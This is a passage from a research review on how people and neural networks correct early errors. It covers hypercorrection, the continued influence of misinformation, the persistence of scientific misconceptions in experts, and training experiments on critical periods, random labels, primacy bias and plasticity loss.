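In that experiment, tones accompanied confident errors more often than most other answers, which might have affected how hard participants listened. Butterfield and Metcalfe therefore ran a second experiment in which a tone came with a random 75% of all feedback, and the results were almost the same. The gamma between confidence in an error and hearing the tone was −.22 in the first experiment and −.21 in the second. But both experiments measured attention without controlling it, so they do not prove that the extra attention caused the corrections.

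Another explanation is that people tend to make confident errors about subjects they know well. Sitzman and colleagues give the example of someone who knows a lot about European geography but names Glasgow as the capital of Scotland. That person has probably heard of Edinburgh and may already half-know that it is the capital. A 2011 experiment by Metcalfe and Finn supports this. People guessed again before seeing the right answer, and their second guess was more likely to be right after a confident error than after an unsure one. Language models may be similar, since *HACK* found that they made confident errors on questions whose right answers they had stored.

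Sitzman and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by delaying the feedback. They reasoned that people who had forgotten how confident they were would be less surprised to be wrong. After a 25-minute delay, students could recall 80% of their confidence ratings to within ten points, down from 97%. But the hypercorrection effect hardly changed, with a gamma of .21 for immediate feedback and .19 for delayed feedback. Lisa Fazio also found in her dissertation, *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010), that delaying the feedback did not reduce the effect. This is only weak evidence against the surprise explanation, because the students saw each question again with its answer and may have thought of the same wrong answer and felt just as sure of it.

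In a further experiment by Sitzman and colleagues, students saw the right answer and then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had known it all along. These ratings were much better than confidence at predicting which errors students would correct, with a gamma of .71 versus .27. When the researchers analysed both measures together, each extra point on the knowledge rating raised the odds of correcting an error by 76% with immediate feedback and 87% with delayed feedback. Confidence made no reliable difference of its own with immediate feedback and only a small one with delayed feedback.

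The comparison may overstate the importance of prior knowledge. The students rated their knowledge after seeing the answer, and an answer that is easy to learn may feel familiar in hindsight. The students also made few very confident errors, since their average confidence in wrong answers was only about 13 to 16 out of 100. A surprise effect that appears mainly at high confidence would therefore be hard to detect.

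Butterfield and Metcalfe had found that confidence predicted correction even across different people's errors on the same question (gamma .22), so easy questions cannot fully explain the hypercorrection effect. But people who get the same question wrong can still differ in how much they know about its subject. Prior knowledge probably accounts for much of the effect, and surprise may add to it.

### When the correction is false

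If surprise makes people learn a correction, they should learn a false one just as well. *Memory and truth* (Metcalfe and Eich, 2019) tested this in five experiments. After students answered each question and rated their confidence, they saw a word in red to remember. The word could be the right answer or a plausible wrong one. The researchers later asked them for the red word and then for the true answer.

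In the largest of these experiments, 40 students answered 128 questions each, and nobody told them which red words were true. When their first answer had been wrong, they remembered the red word better the more confident they had been, whether it was true (gamma = .32) or false (.12). The gamma for false words rises to .21 when cases in which the false word matched the student's error are excluded. But when their first answer had been right and the red word was false, they remembered the false word worse the more confident they had been (−.17).

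Surprise alone cannot explain this, because feedback that contradicts a confident right answer should be as surprising as feedback that contradicts a confident error. Metcalfe and Eich suggest that students judged whether the feedback was true and could often recognise false feedback when they already knew the right answer. Prior knowledge of the right answer cannot fully explain it either, because it would not help students remember false feedback given after an error. Broader knowledge of the subject might help, if it makes any plausible answer easier to remember.

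The same openness that helps people correct a confident error can therefore lead them to replace it with another error. False feedback changed right answers less often, but it still had an effect. When students had first answered correctly, they gave the right answer on the final test 87% of the time after seeing a false word in red, and 95% of the time after the red word confirmed their answer. Ordinary supervised training doesn't protect right answers in this way, because it moves a model towards whatever answer the training text contains.

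Whether students knew that a correction was reliable also mattered. In the first two experiments, the red word was always true after an error and false after a right answer. Students in the first experiment were not told this, and by the final test they were no more likely to have corrected their confident errors than their unsure ones. In the second experiment, students were told whether each word was true, and on the final test they were still more likely to have corrected their confident errors than their unsure ones (gamma .25). Each of these experiments had only 29 participants.

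Most of this research uses trivia questions, but *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018) tested students in an introductory horticulture course on its material. They answered questions, rated their confidence, saw the correct answers and took a later test. The hypercorrection effect appeared here too, with students more likely to correct errors they had made with high confidence. Students who already knew more about the material tended to be more confident in their errors and better at correcting them. Part of the effect may therefore come from differences between students rather than from confident errors being easier for any one student to correct.

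### Retracted information still affects reasoning

The participants in these experiments received a new answer to replace the old one and were asked for it directly on the retest. But many corrections only withdraw a claim, and people may then have to reason about something else that the claim affected. They often keep relying on the withdrawn claim when they do, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*.

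The standard experiment uses a story about a warehouse fire. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used it in 1988, and Johnson and Seifert developed it in 1994. Participants read 13 short messages in order and cannot go back. The fifth message reports that a closet contained paint cans and gas cylinders, which suggests that careless storage caused the fire. A later message corrects this by saying that the closet was empty. Participants then answer questions about the fire, including some that require them to infer its cause. The researchers count the answers that rely on the paint and gas, and compare this count with the count for a group that read no correction. A correction typically cuts the count by half at most.

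*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect* describes earlier work showing that people do this even when they remember the correction, so forgetting alone does not explain it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* gives evidence that people build a mental model of the event and do not fully update it when they read the retraction. In one story of this kind, a waterworks closes after dead fish appear in the water, and the report first blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals. Readers who later learn that no evidence incriminates the company still tend to agree that it should take responsibility.

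In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang told some participants about the continued influence effect before they read the story. This warning reduced their reliance on the retracted information but did not eliminate it. A general warning that people do not always check facts before publishing them was less effective.

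The wording of the correction also matters. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an eye-movement study, found that retracted information had less influence when the retraction explicitly repeated it. This is evidence against some researchers' worry that repeating a false claim would make it more familiar and so more believable. In the cake example, it suggests a person would benefit more from reading "350, not 450" than from reading "350" alone. The same may not be true of training a language model.

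*Did he or didn't he?* describes mixed results on whether retracted accusations continue to affect people's impressions of a person. The effect may sometimes be absent because these experiments often present a list of unrelated behaviours, so the false accusation does not explain anything else. In the warehouse story, by contrast, the paint and gas explain the fire.

In experiments on continued influence, participants typically learn the false information only a few minutes before the retraction. An error can therefore persist without being old or firmly held if people have used it to explain something. A model's conclusions about bakery ovens could likewise persist after the 450 is corrected.

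### The dispute over corrections of science misinformation

Researchers disagree about how well corrections work for false claims about science. In 2023, Chan and Albarracín published a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many separate studies. It was later corrected because they had miscoded some results. The corrected version covered 75 studies and 245 effects, and still concluded that attempts to debunk such misinformation "were, on average, not successful". The average effect was *d* = 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26), where *d* is the difference between two average ratings, measured in standard deviations.

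This average combined two different measures:

correction effect = belief after the false claim − belief after the correction

persistence effect = belief after the correction − belief without the false claim

Chan and Albarracín gave the persistence effects a negative sign and averaged them with the correction effects. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to judging the diet of someone who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five. Averaging the five pounds lost (+5) with the five still to lose (−5) would suggest that the diet did nothing. When Simmons separated the two measures, the average correction effect was 0.48 and the average persistence effect, with its sign reversed, was −0.39, which means that people had partly changed their beliefs after a correction.

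Lucy Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They estimated that 35% of the papers they checked cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections have little or no effect on science misinformation.

Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the method in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They had used "debunking" to mean removing a misconception, not just weakening it, and a score of zero on their scale meant people had corrected as much of the misinformation as they still believed. Only 28% of the experiments measured both correction and persistence, so combining the two let them use more of the evidence. They also found signs of publication bias. The correction results seemed to be missing studies in which corrections failed, and the persistence results studies in which little misinformation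 persisted. The combined results looked more balanced.

The reply also disputed how other researchers had used the meta-analysis. Lucy Butler and colleagues found that 18 of 52 papers cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections are ineffective, but Chan and Albarracín counted six. They put the correction effect at 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. Simmons's figure is higher because he used a different statistical model.

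The objection to the combined average is convincing. A result of zero would mean that corrections had removed about half of the false claim's effect, and few readers would take "not successful" to mean that. The more balanced combined results do not solve the problem of publication bias, since two opposite biases can cancel out in a combined plot while distorting both separate estimates. But the reply gives good reason to suspect that 0.39 and 0.48 are too high.

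*Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* reproduced the main results but found that the effect became statistically significant under other methods. Simmons advises against relying even on the separate averages, because the studies differ so much. Both sides of the dispute accept that corrections can reduce belief in false claims without eliminating it, which is consistent with the results of the warehouse experiment.

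### Limits of the designs

Researchers cannot easily give someone a confident error about a subject they have known for years, so these experiments compare errors that people happened to make. The confident and unsure errors therefore differ in more than confidence, including in how much the person knows about the subject. Confident errors are also rare, so estimates of how people correct them rest on few cases. In the 2001 experiment, only 11% of the most confident answers were wrong.

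None of the studies recorded when a participant had acquired an error. A student might have believed for fifteen years that camels store water in their humps, or guessed it during the test and felt sure. So the experiments can show how confidence relates to correction, but not whether an error lasts longer because it came early. Many participants were university students. Metcalfe and Eich note that children also show the hypercorrection effect and that older adults show it less strongly.

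Most experiments on hypercorrection use trivia, where one word can replace another without affecting the person's other beliefs. They also typically give one correction and test people again within minutes or days. In Butler, Fazio and Marsh's study, some errors had returned after a week, but a single correction is very different from the repeated corrections that a language model may receive during training. People in these studies also had little chance to become more competent between tests. Scientific training is a closer human parallel to capability growth, since trained scientists may still hold misconceptions they acquired as children.

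## Whether experts lose the misconceptions they began with

Children form ideas about nature long before anyone teaches them science. Many think the Sun is alive because it moves, and many people grow up believing that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun then. Some of these children become biologists or physicists and give the scientific answer for the rest of their careers.

Psychologists call the move from a naive idea to a scientific one *conceptual change*, and they have two accounts of it. On the replacement account, learning the science rebuilds the person's concepts, and the old idea no longer exists. Young and Shtulman (2020), in *How Children’s Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, compare this to remodelling a house, which erases the original layout. Shtulman and Lombrozo, in *Bundles of Contradiction*, put forward the coexistence account, on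 which the old idea stays in memory beside the new one, and the person has to hold it back, or *inhibit* it, to answer correctly. When fine-tuning seems to remove a behaviour from a model, there is a similar question of whether the behaviour is gone or only suppressed.

If training replaces the old idea, a trained person should judge "The Earth revolves around the Sun" as easily as "The Moon revolves around the Earth". If the old idea remains alongside the new one, the sentence about the Sun should take longer to judge and lead to more mistakes, because the old idea gives the wrong answer to it. Old errors should also return when people have no time to suppress them, much as some students' confident errors returned after a week.

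### Fast judgements by students and scientists

In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) had 65 undergraduates judge 200 statements as true or false, as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. The statements covered ten topics, from fractions to evolution. In half of them intuition and science agree ("Rocks are composed of matter"), and in the other half they conflict ("Air is composed of matter"). On average across the ten topics, the students were right 84% of the time when intuition agreed with science and 63% of the time when it didn't. They also took about a third of a second longer to answer when the two conflicted. The delay appeared in all ten topics and was statistically reliable in eight, or nine when the researchers counted only right answers.

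The delays are better evidence for coexistence than the mistakes are. In evolution and mechanics, the students got only about half of the conflicting statements right, as they would have by guessing, so many of them had probably never learned the science. Mistakes by students who have only the naive theory don't show whether it survives conceptual change. But even a delay on a right answer may have other causes. For example, Shtulman and Valcarcel counted "Fire is composed of matter" as false, and a student who knows that flames contain hot gas has a good reason to hesitate.

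Shtulman and Valcarcel also asked whether naive theories fade. The gap in accuracy was 19 percentage points in subjects where children usually give up the naive theory before the age of ten, and 23 points in subjects where they give it up later, if at all. They concluded that a naive theory loses influence the longer a person has held the scientific one. They reported the same pattern for response times, but their averages for the separate subjects show the opposite, with a delay of about 376 milliseconds in the early subjects and 300 in the late ones. The evidence for fading is therefore weak. In *science fact or fiction*, an Occidental College article about the 2012 version of this research, Shtulman says scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" a person's first intuitions.

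Students may not have had enough training, so *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge* (Goldberg and Thompson-Schill, 2009) also tested university biology professors. Undergraduates who had to decide quickly whether things were alive were slower and less accurate with plants than with animals. The professors had the same difficulty, though the effect was smaller. This fits a childhood belief that plants aren't alive, weakened by years of work on living things but still present. However, animals may also be more typical examples of living things, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and that would slow people down with plants even if they held no false belief.

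Deborah Kelemen and colleagues used a stronger design in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), comparing scientists under time pressure with similar scientists who had no time limit. According to Jarrett's *The unscientific thinking that forever lingers in the minds of physics professors* (2012), 80 physical scientists judged 100 sentences, some of which wrongly gave nature a purpose, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Scientists with just over three seconds per sentence accepted 29% of these, and those with unlimited time accepted 15%. Time pressure barely changed judgements of other false statements, so the scientists under pressure were not just making more mistakes of every kind.

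The scientists did better than students and members of the public, who accepted about half of the purpose statements. But in a second experiment, humanities scholars did as well as the scientists. Long education of any kind may help people resist such explanations, or people who resist them may be more likely to become academics.

When a misconception comes back under pressure, people may have worked it out again rather than kept it since childhood. Someone who knows that oxygen is useful to animals, for example, could easily conclude that trees make it for them. The same doubt applies to patients with Alzheimer's disease. Young and Shtulman note that these patients make the same mistakes as preschoolers about what is alive, even when they have plenty of time. Their childhood idea may have outlasted the scientific one. But a patient who has forgotten the scientific definition of life might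 also decide anew that things that move are alive, because movement is the most obvious thing that animals have in common.

Teaching can change people's answers without removing their hesitation. In earlier work by Young and Shtulman, adults took short tutorials on the scientific meanings of "life" and "matter". The tutorials helped them close the gap in accuracy between intuitive and counterintuitive statements but not the gap in speed, which a test that recorded only answers would have missed.

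### Brain scans of physicists

*An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* (Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues, 2021) scanned the brains of 25 people with physics doctorates while they judged 64 statements about physics and 64 about biology, with at most ten seconds for each. The table shows their answers beside those of Shtulman and Valcarcel's students, although the two groups judged different statements.

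| Who judged what | Right when intuition agrees | Right when it conflicts | Time when intuition agrees | Time when it conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, ten subjects | 84% | 63% | 3.43 s | 3.77 s |
| Physicists, physics | 96% | 81% | 3.54 s | 4.18 s |
| Physicists, biology | 90% | 76% | 3.18 s | 3.46 s |

Even in their own field, the physicists were wrong about one time in five when intuition was misleading. They also hesitated more over physics than over biology, the opposite of what you would expect if training weakens naive ideas. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues warn that the statements in the two fields differed in length, and they think the physicists probably did more conceptual reasoning about physics. If so, part of the delay comes from knowledge, because a physicist who can think of more conditions and exceptions has more to check before answering. A slow answer therefore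 doesn't prove that the physicist still holds the false belief.

Researchers turned to brain imaging partly because people may not be able to report the conflict. *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an argument that experts cannot detect such interference in their own thinking, which would make interviews and questionnaires useless for studying it. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which roughly indicate which brain regions are working harder.

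Masson and colleagues used brain imaging in 2014 to study the belief that a single wire is enough to light a bulb. They showed diagrams of simple electric circuits to undergraduates who had taken at least five college physics courses, and to arts and humanities students who had taken no physics in high school or college. The physics students had more activity in the inferior and middle frontal gyri, which researchers link to inhibition, and in the anterior cingulate cortex, which they link to detecting errors and conflict. When Allaire-Duquette and colleagues scanned physicists, the same two frontal regions were more active for physics statements that conflicted with intuition than for those that agreed with it. Contrary to their prediction, the anterior cingulate showed this difference for biology statements but not for physics ones. They suggest that the physicists were less sure of their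 answers in biology.

Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is called *reverse inference*, and it is weak when the region has several functions. Suppose a frontal region is active in 80% of tasks that require inhibition and in 40% of tasks that don't. Activity there then only doubles the odds that someone is inhibiting something. The middle frontal gyrus is also involved in working memory and in switching between tasks, and a difficult statement may require both. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat inhibition as a hypothesis. Their comparison for the two fields combined passed a strict correction for testing many brain locations at once, but the results for physics alone used a looser threshold.

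*An Understanding of (Mis)Understanders* (Versteeg, Hafkemeijer and colleagues, 2020) found no sign of extra inhibition, and noted that most earlier studies of this kind, including the one on circuits, had not shown it at corrected thresholds either. The researchers scanned students of medicine and related subjects as they watched short films of a blood cell entering a narrow section of a vessel. Blood speeds up there, but many people expect it to slow down, like cars where a road narrows. Although all the students had learned about this in their courses, 27 of the 47 in the analysis gave the wrong answer to more than 99% of the relevant films, and rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5.

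The 20 students who understood the principle had no more activity in any brain region than the others did. They answered more slowly, but they were also slower on films in which the vessel didn't narrow, so the misconception can't have caused the whole delay. The lack of extra activity counts against the coexistence account but doesn't refute it, because the groups were small and some of the students who understood may never have had the misconception, in which case they had nothing to inhibit.

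### What later experience and teaching do to an old idea

Allaire-Duquette and colleagues note that everyday life keeps reinforcing many naive ideas. If these ideas do survive a doctorate, that reinforcement may be the reason, rather than how early they formed. For example, anyone who moves a hand towards a stove feels more heat, which supports the idea that the Earth must be closer to the Sun in summer. Children also believe early on that a person could move a marble by thought alone, but they seem to give up that idea more easily. A false oven temperature of 450 is more like the marble belief, unless later text happens to repeat it.

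Falling objects are a complicated case because experience supports the naive idea that heavier things fall faster, and the idea is sometimes right. Potvin, Chastenay and colleagues (2023), in *An understanding of falling bodies across schooling and experience*, tested 953 people, from young children to university physics teachers. Participants answered 60 problems about two objects dropped from a 100-storey building, either on Earth or on the airless Moon. For each problem, they quickly chose which object would land first or said that both would land together. All objects land together on the Moon, but on Earth air slows a light ball more than a heavy one of the same size, so a tennis ball filled with metal lands before an ordinary one.

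People with more schooling and teaching experience relied less on the rule that the heavier object always lands first (a correlation of −0.32), but more on another false rule, that all objects land together even in air (0.37). Secondary and college physics teachers did very well on the Moon problems but scored close to 33% on the Earth problems, about what they would get by guessing among three answers. They had learned a principle that holds in a vacuum and applied it in air. University physics teachers mostly avoided the mistake, though there were only nine of them. Potvin and colleagues also found the mistake in published research. A 1983 diagnostic test asked whether a 5-pound ball or a 50-pound ball of the same size would hit the ground first when dropped from a roof, and gave "at the same time" as the correct answer.

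So an early error became less common as people learned physics, but the rule taught to correct it led to a new error. The taught rule also seemed to interfere more with right answers than the old one did. University teachers took over half a second longer when they had to go against it, whereas the old rule about heavier objects slowed down only the youngest group. Potvin and colleagues caution that the old rule gives the right answer to many of the easier problems, which could hide its interference. They also tested each person only once, so the older and better-trained participants were different people from the beginners. Those who went on to teach physics may have had different ideas about falling objects from the start.

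### Whether skill makes people more rigid

Correct knowledge can also hinder an expert. In the *Einstellung* effect, the first good idea that comes to mind prevents someone from finding a better one. In a 2008 chess study, *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave players positions that could be won by a familiar method or by a quicker but less familiar one. Expert players who had found the familiar method said they were looking for something better, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered for the solution they already had.

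In *Inflexibility of experts*, the same researchers measured how much this impaired players of different strengths. When the familiar solution was available, experts were about as good at finding the better one as players three standard deviations less skilled normally are. But in this task, the stronger the experts were, the less the familiar solution affected them. This may be because skill makes players more flexible, or because flexible players are more likely to become strong.

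The familiar solution did win the game, so it was not an error in the sense of a false belief, and nobody had told the players it was wrong. They were more like the reward learner that settled on a tolerable 360 and stopped trying 350.

Erik Dane argued in *Reconsidering the Trade-off Between Expertise and Flexibility* (2010) that expertise can bring *cognitive entrenchment*, meaning that a person's organised knowledge of a field becomes very stable. The term covers correct knowledge as well as errors. Dane expected the effect to be weaker in experts who work in changing conditions or regularly attend to things outside their field. If so, a specialist with a fixed routine could become rigid while a chess master who faces new positions in every game stays flexible. But the paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

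To find out whether skill itself makes people more or less rigid, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first lessons to expertise. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues recommend this for future work on scientists. Such a study takes decades with people, but researchers can train a neural network from start to finish in hours or weeks and choose what it learns first.

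## Training experiments that change what a network learns first

Researchers test how early training affects a network by training copies of it on different data and then giving all the copies the same later training. In some of these experiments, the early data had false labels. The networks stopped giving the false answers once later training supplied the true ones, but many still ended up worse at the task than networks that had started fresh. In the most direct test, this lasting damage was largest in small networks and almost absent in large ones.

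### Blur, noise and wrong labels

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained a network to recognise objects in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For the first part of training, they blurred every photograph to imitate a childhood cataract, shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained the network on sharp pictures for another 160 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never became as accurate as one trained only on sharp pictures, and in the worst cases it made about three times as many errors.

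The researchers also applied blur for 40 epochs at different points in training. It did the most harm at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none once accuracy had levelled off. A critical period also appeared when they kept the step size constant, so the network's failure to recover was probably not due only to the step size shrinking, which it otherwise did by 3% per epoch, reaching about a sixth of its original value by epoch 60.

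Other bad starts did less harm. When the early pictures were upside down, or the early labels were swapped so that every cat was labelled "truck", the network soon caught up with one that had started normally. Replacing the pictures with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur is worse because the network wrongly learns from it that photographs contain no fine detail, whereas it learns nothing about photographs from noise. After a long period of blur, the network relied mainly on its last layers, and the middle layers, which normally process detail, stayed underdeveloped even after the pictures became sharp.

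Teaching a model a false oven temperature for cakes is more like scrambling labels than blurring images. The model has to associate a different number with cakes, but it can keep processing text about ovens and baking in the same way.

Scrambled labels still follow a rule, since all cats get the same wrong name. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019, *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*) removed the rule by giving each photograph a random label. They trained networks to memorise these labels, then retrained them on the same photographs with the right labels. One standard network, ResNet18, learned the right label for every training photograph, but it labelled only 56% of new photographs correctly, compared with 85% for a network trained on the right labels from the start.

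The size of the harm depended on the method of later training:

| Later training | Accuracy after a fresh start | Accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With randomly cropped and flipped copies of the pictures | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum (part of each update carries over to the next) | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With the penalty and the altered copies | 94.7% | 94.2% |

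Plain training moved the damaged network's weights only about a fifth as far as it moved a fresh network's, just far enough to fit the correct labels. The other methods moved them much further. These methods are standard practice, so the fall to 56% is closer to a worst case than to what a developer should expect.

*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) tested a remedy on a network that fit its training data perfectly but had 48% test accuracy because of earlier training on random labels. Ordinary training would not have improved it, because there were no training errors left to correct. Adding random noise to the labels kept the weights changing, and the network's test accuracy rose to within 1% of normal.

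Training on random labels can speed up later learning. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained networks on 20,000 randomly labelled photographs and then on 25,000 different ones. The networks learned the new photographs faster or more slowly than a fresh network, depending on the initial weights and the number of random categories. The speedup came partly from the first layer, which had adapted to patterns common to all photographs. Later layers slowed learning because they had specialised in the old labels, leaving some units inactive. Even where learning was faster, final accuracy on real labels was lower.

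### Correct early data can do harm too

Early training can lower a network's final accuracy even when all the labels are correct. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on a random half of a set of pictures and then on the whole set. Developers call this a *warm start*, and it can save time when new data arrive. A ResNet with a warm start reached 74.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.0% for one trained on the whole set from the beginning. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories, the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%.

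Even a few epochs of training on the half set caused some harm. Logistic regression, a simpler model without hidden layers, was hardly affected (33.3% versus 33.8% on CIFAR-10). Its training problem is *convex*, meaning it has no inferior solutions to get stuck in.

Ash and Adams tried many combinations of step size and batch size, and some warm-started networks did catch up. However, these took about as long to train as fresh networks, and their final weights bore little relation to the ones they had started with. They had in effect forgotten the first round. A better remedy, which Ash and Adams call *shrink and perturb*, changes every weight before the new data arrive:

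new weight = λ × old weight + a small random number

Here λ is between 0 and 1. In simple networks, shrinking the weights makes the network less confident in its preferred answer for each picture without changing that answer. In a warm-started network, unfamiliar pictures produce much larger gradients than familiar ones, and shrinking the weights reduces this difference.

These results make experiments with false labels harder to interpret. If a network does badly after first training on random labels, part of the damage may come from the narrowness of that early training rather than the false labels. A good comparison would therefore include a network first trained on an equally narrow set of true labels.

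### Primacy bias in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, or learning by reward, the learner (called an *agent*) often stores its past experience and trains on it repeatedly. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) showed that too much of this training early on can do lasting harm. In one experiment, an agent had to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After it had recorded only 100 steps of experience, the researchers updated it 100,000 times on those steps, then let it train normally. It still hadn't recovered after almost a million new steps.

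They described this as overfitting, meaning that the agent had fitted its early experience so closely that it could no longer learn from what came later. They then tested whether the later experience was too poor to learn from. They took an agent that was failing because it updated nine times per step and gave its stored experience to a fresh agent of the same design, which soon performed well. Unlike a bandit learner that has stopped trying the better action, the failing agent had the evidence it needed but could not learn from it.

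Nikishin and colleagues' remedy was to periodically reset the last few layers to new random weights while keeping the stored experience. For an agent playing Atari games, resetting only the last of five layers raised the average score, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results, from 0.38 to 0.48. For an agent controlling simulated bodies from camera images, resetting the last three of seven layers raised it from 569 to 762. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered quickly. Deleting the stored experience as well was very harmful, so the agent still needed that experience even though it benefited from losing some of what it had learned.

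Two years later, *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) repeated the 100,000 early updates on a simpler task and found a different cause. These agents estimate each action's value, the total future reward it should bring. During the early updates, the estimates grew enormously, even for actions in the stored data. An overfitted network should be accurate on that data, so overfitting could not be the main problem.

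The agent learns each value partly from its own estimate of what will happen next. Hussing and colleagues think that the agent overestimated the value of actions it had never tried, then used those overestimates as targets for further training. The optimiser's momentum made these overestimates grow faster. The error clearly compounds, because a false estimate raises the targets that the network learns from next. In ordinary training with many updates per step, the estimates could grow uncontrollably at any point, not just early on.

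The agents could still recover, but those that had received more early updates took longer. When Hussing and colleagues rescaled the features entering the last layer to a fixed length, the values no longer diverged, and the agent began to learn as soon as normal training started, without any resets.

### Why networks lose plasticity

Researchers now usually treat primacy bias as part of a broader problem, loss of plasticity. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by comparing a used network with a fresh one:

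loss of plasticity = error of the used network after training on a new task − error of a fresh network after the same training

Their survey describes several changes inside networks that may be responsible, including units becoming inactive. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every training example, it receives no gradient and may never become active again. Researchers also count units as *dormant* if their average activity is a tiny fraction of their layer's average.

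Weights also tend to grow during training, which can make the error more sensitive to changes in the weights and so make training unstable. In networks that rescale their internal signals, larger weights can also reduce the effect of each update.

A third possibility is that the network's features collapse. Features are the numbers that the last hidden layer outputs for an input. If they all start to rise and fall together, the output layer receives nearly the same information about inputs that need different answers. Researchers measure this with the *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary.

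Klein and colleagues report that the field has moved away from early overfitting and towards explanations based on properties researchers can measure inside the network. Hussing and colleagues' experiment gives another reason for this shift, since the network thought to have overfitted its early data had not fit that data. But researchers still don't know which of the measured symptoms cause the problem. For example, inactive units and collapsed features often appear together, and it is unclear whether either causes the other.

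Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and went through the cycle repeatedly. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. In most of the models, practice with other languages helped at first, but in all of them more training eventually made Vietnamese harder to learn. The effect was fairly small. It began later in larger models, roughly according to

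number of language blocks before the decline = 0.000013 × (number of parameters)^0.83

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. If the formula holds for much larger models, the decline would start after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes in the training data were not the only cause.

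None of the usual symptoms of plasticity loss explained the results. Weights shrank in one model while its plasticity was falling, and grew in another while that model was still improving. The share of dormant units rose in two of the three models the paper examines most closely, but not in the smallest, which had lost the most plasticity. Whatever the mechanism, loss of plasticity slows new learning whether the material is true or false, so it would slow the correction of an early error just as it slows the learning of Vietnamese.

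A network may also be slow to learn new material because it keeps using old features that work well enough. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) taught a classifier to recognise handwritten digits from data in which some digits were much more common than others, then trained it further by rewarding right answers. The more uneven the early data had been, the longer the classifier took to master the rare digits and the fewer of its weights changed. They call this *lazy* learning, in which a network adjusts how it uses its existing features but builds few new ones. They also found signs of it in language models, where training by reward changed features much less than training on examples did.

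However, the delay with rare digits may have a simpler cause. A classifier that seldom guesses a rare digit receives few rewards for it, which would slow reward training even if the network had lost none of its ability to learn.

### Random labels in narrow and wide networks

Harwani and Zheng ran the most direct test of whether early errors do lasting harm and whether a larger network avoids it. They define *primacy sensitivity* for two networks of the same size:

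primacy sensitivity = final error after starting with other material − final error after starting with the target task

Both networks go through the same second phase, which is infinitely long by definition. In practice, Harwani and Zheng ran it until performance on the target task stopped improving. A positive result means that the early material still interferes with the target task, whether or not the network retains that material.

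Their image classifiers had two hidden layers and learned to recognise handwritten digits, items of clothing or Japanese characters. In each pair, one network trained on the target task for its first 30,000 updates. The other trained on the same kind of pictures with fixed random labels, so it learned to give arbitrary answers reliably. Both networks then trained for another 120,000 updates. Three out of every four of these used the target task, and the fourth used random labels. These labels were a new set, so neither network trained on the original ones during this phase.

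Narrow networks did substantially worse on the target task if they had first trained on random labels. The harm fell sharply as the networks became wider, and in the widest ones the initial training made almost no difference. Equally narrow networks learned the target task well when they trained on it from the start, so size alone does not explain the narrow networks' poor performance.

By then, the networks had mostly forgotten the early labels. The narrow networks had learned them to high accuracy in the first phase but scored much lower on them by the end, and networks of every width tended to finish with low scores. The false answers were therefore not entrenched, although in the narrow networks they still had a measurable effect on the target task.

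Harwani and Zheng looked for an explanation in the hidden units. They listed the units that responded most strongly to the random-label pictures at the end of the first phase, and those that responded most strongly to the target pictures at the end of the second. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of units on both lists by the number on at least one. If each list has ten units and they share five, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33.

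The overlap was largest in narrow networks, and both the overlap and the harm generally fell as the networks widened. A wide network may have enough unused units to learn the target task without converting units already used for the random labels, as a narrow one must. This evidence is only correlational, and the pattern was less clear for the most active units, whose overlap rose again in larger networks.

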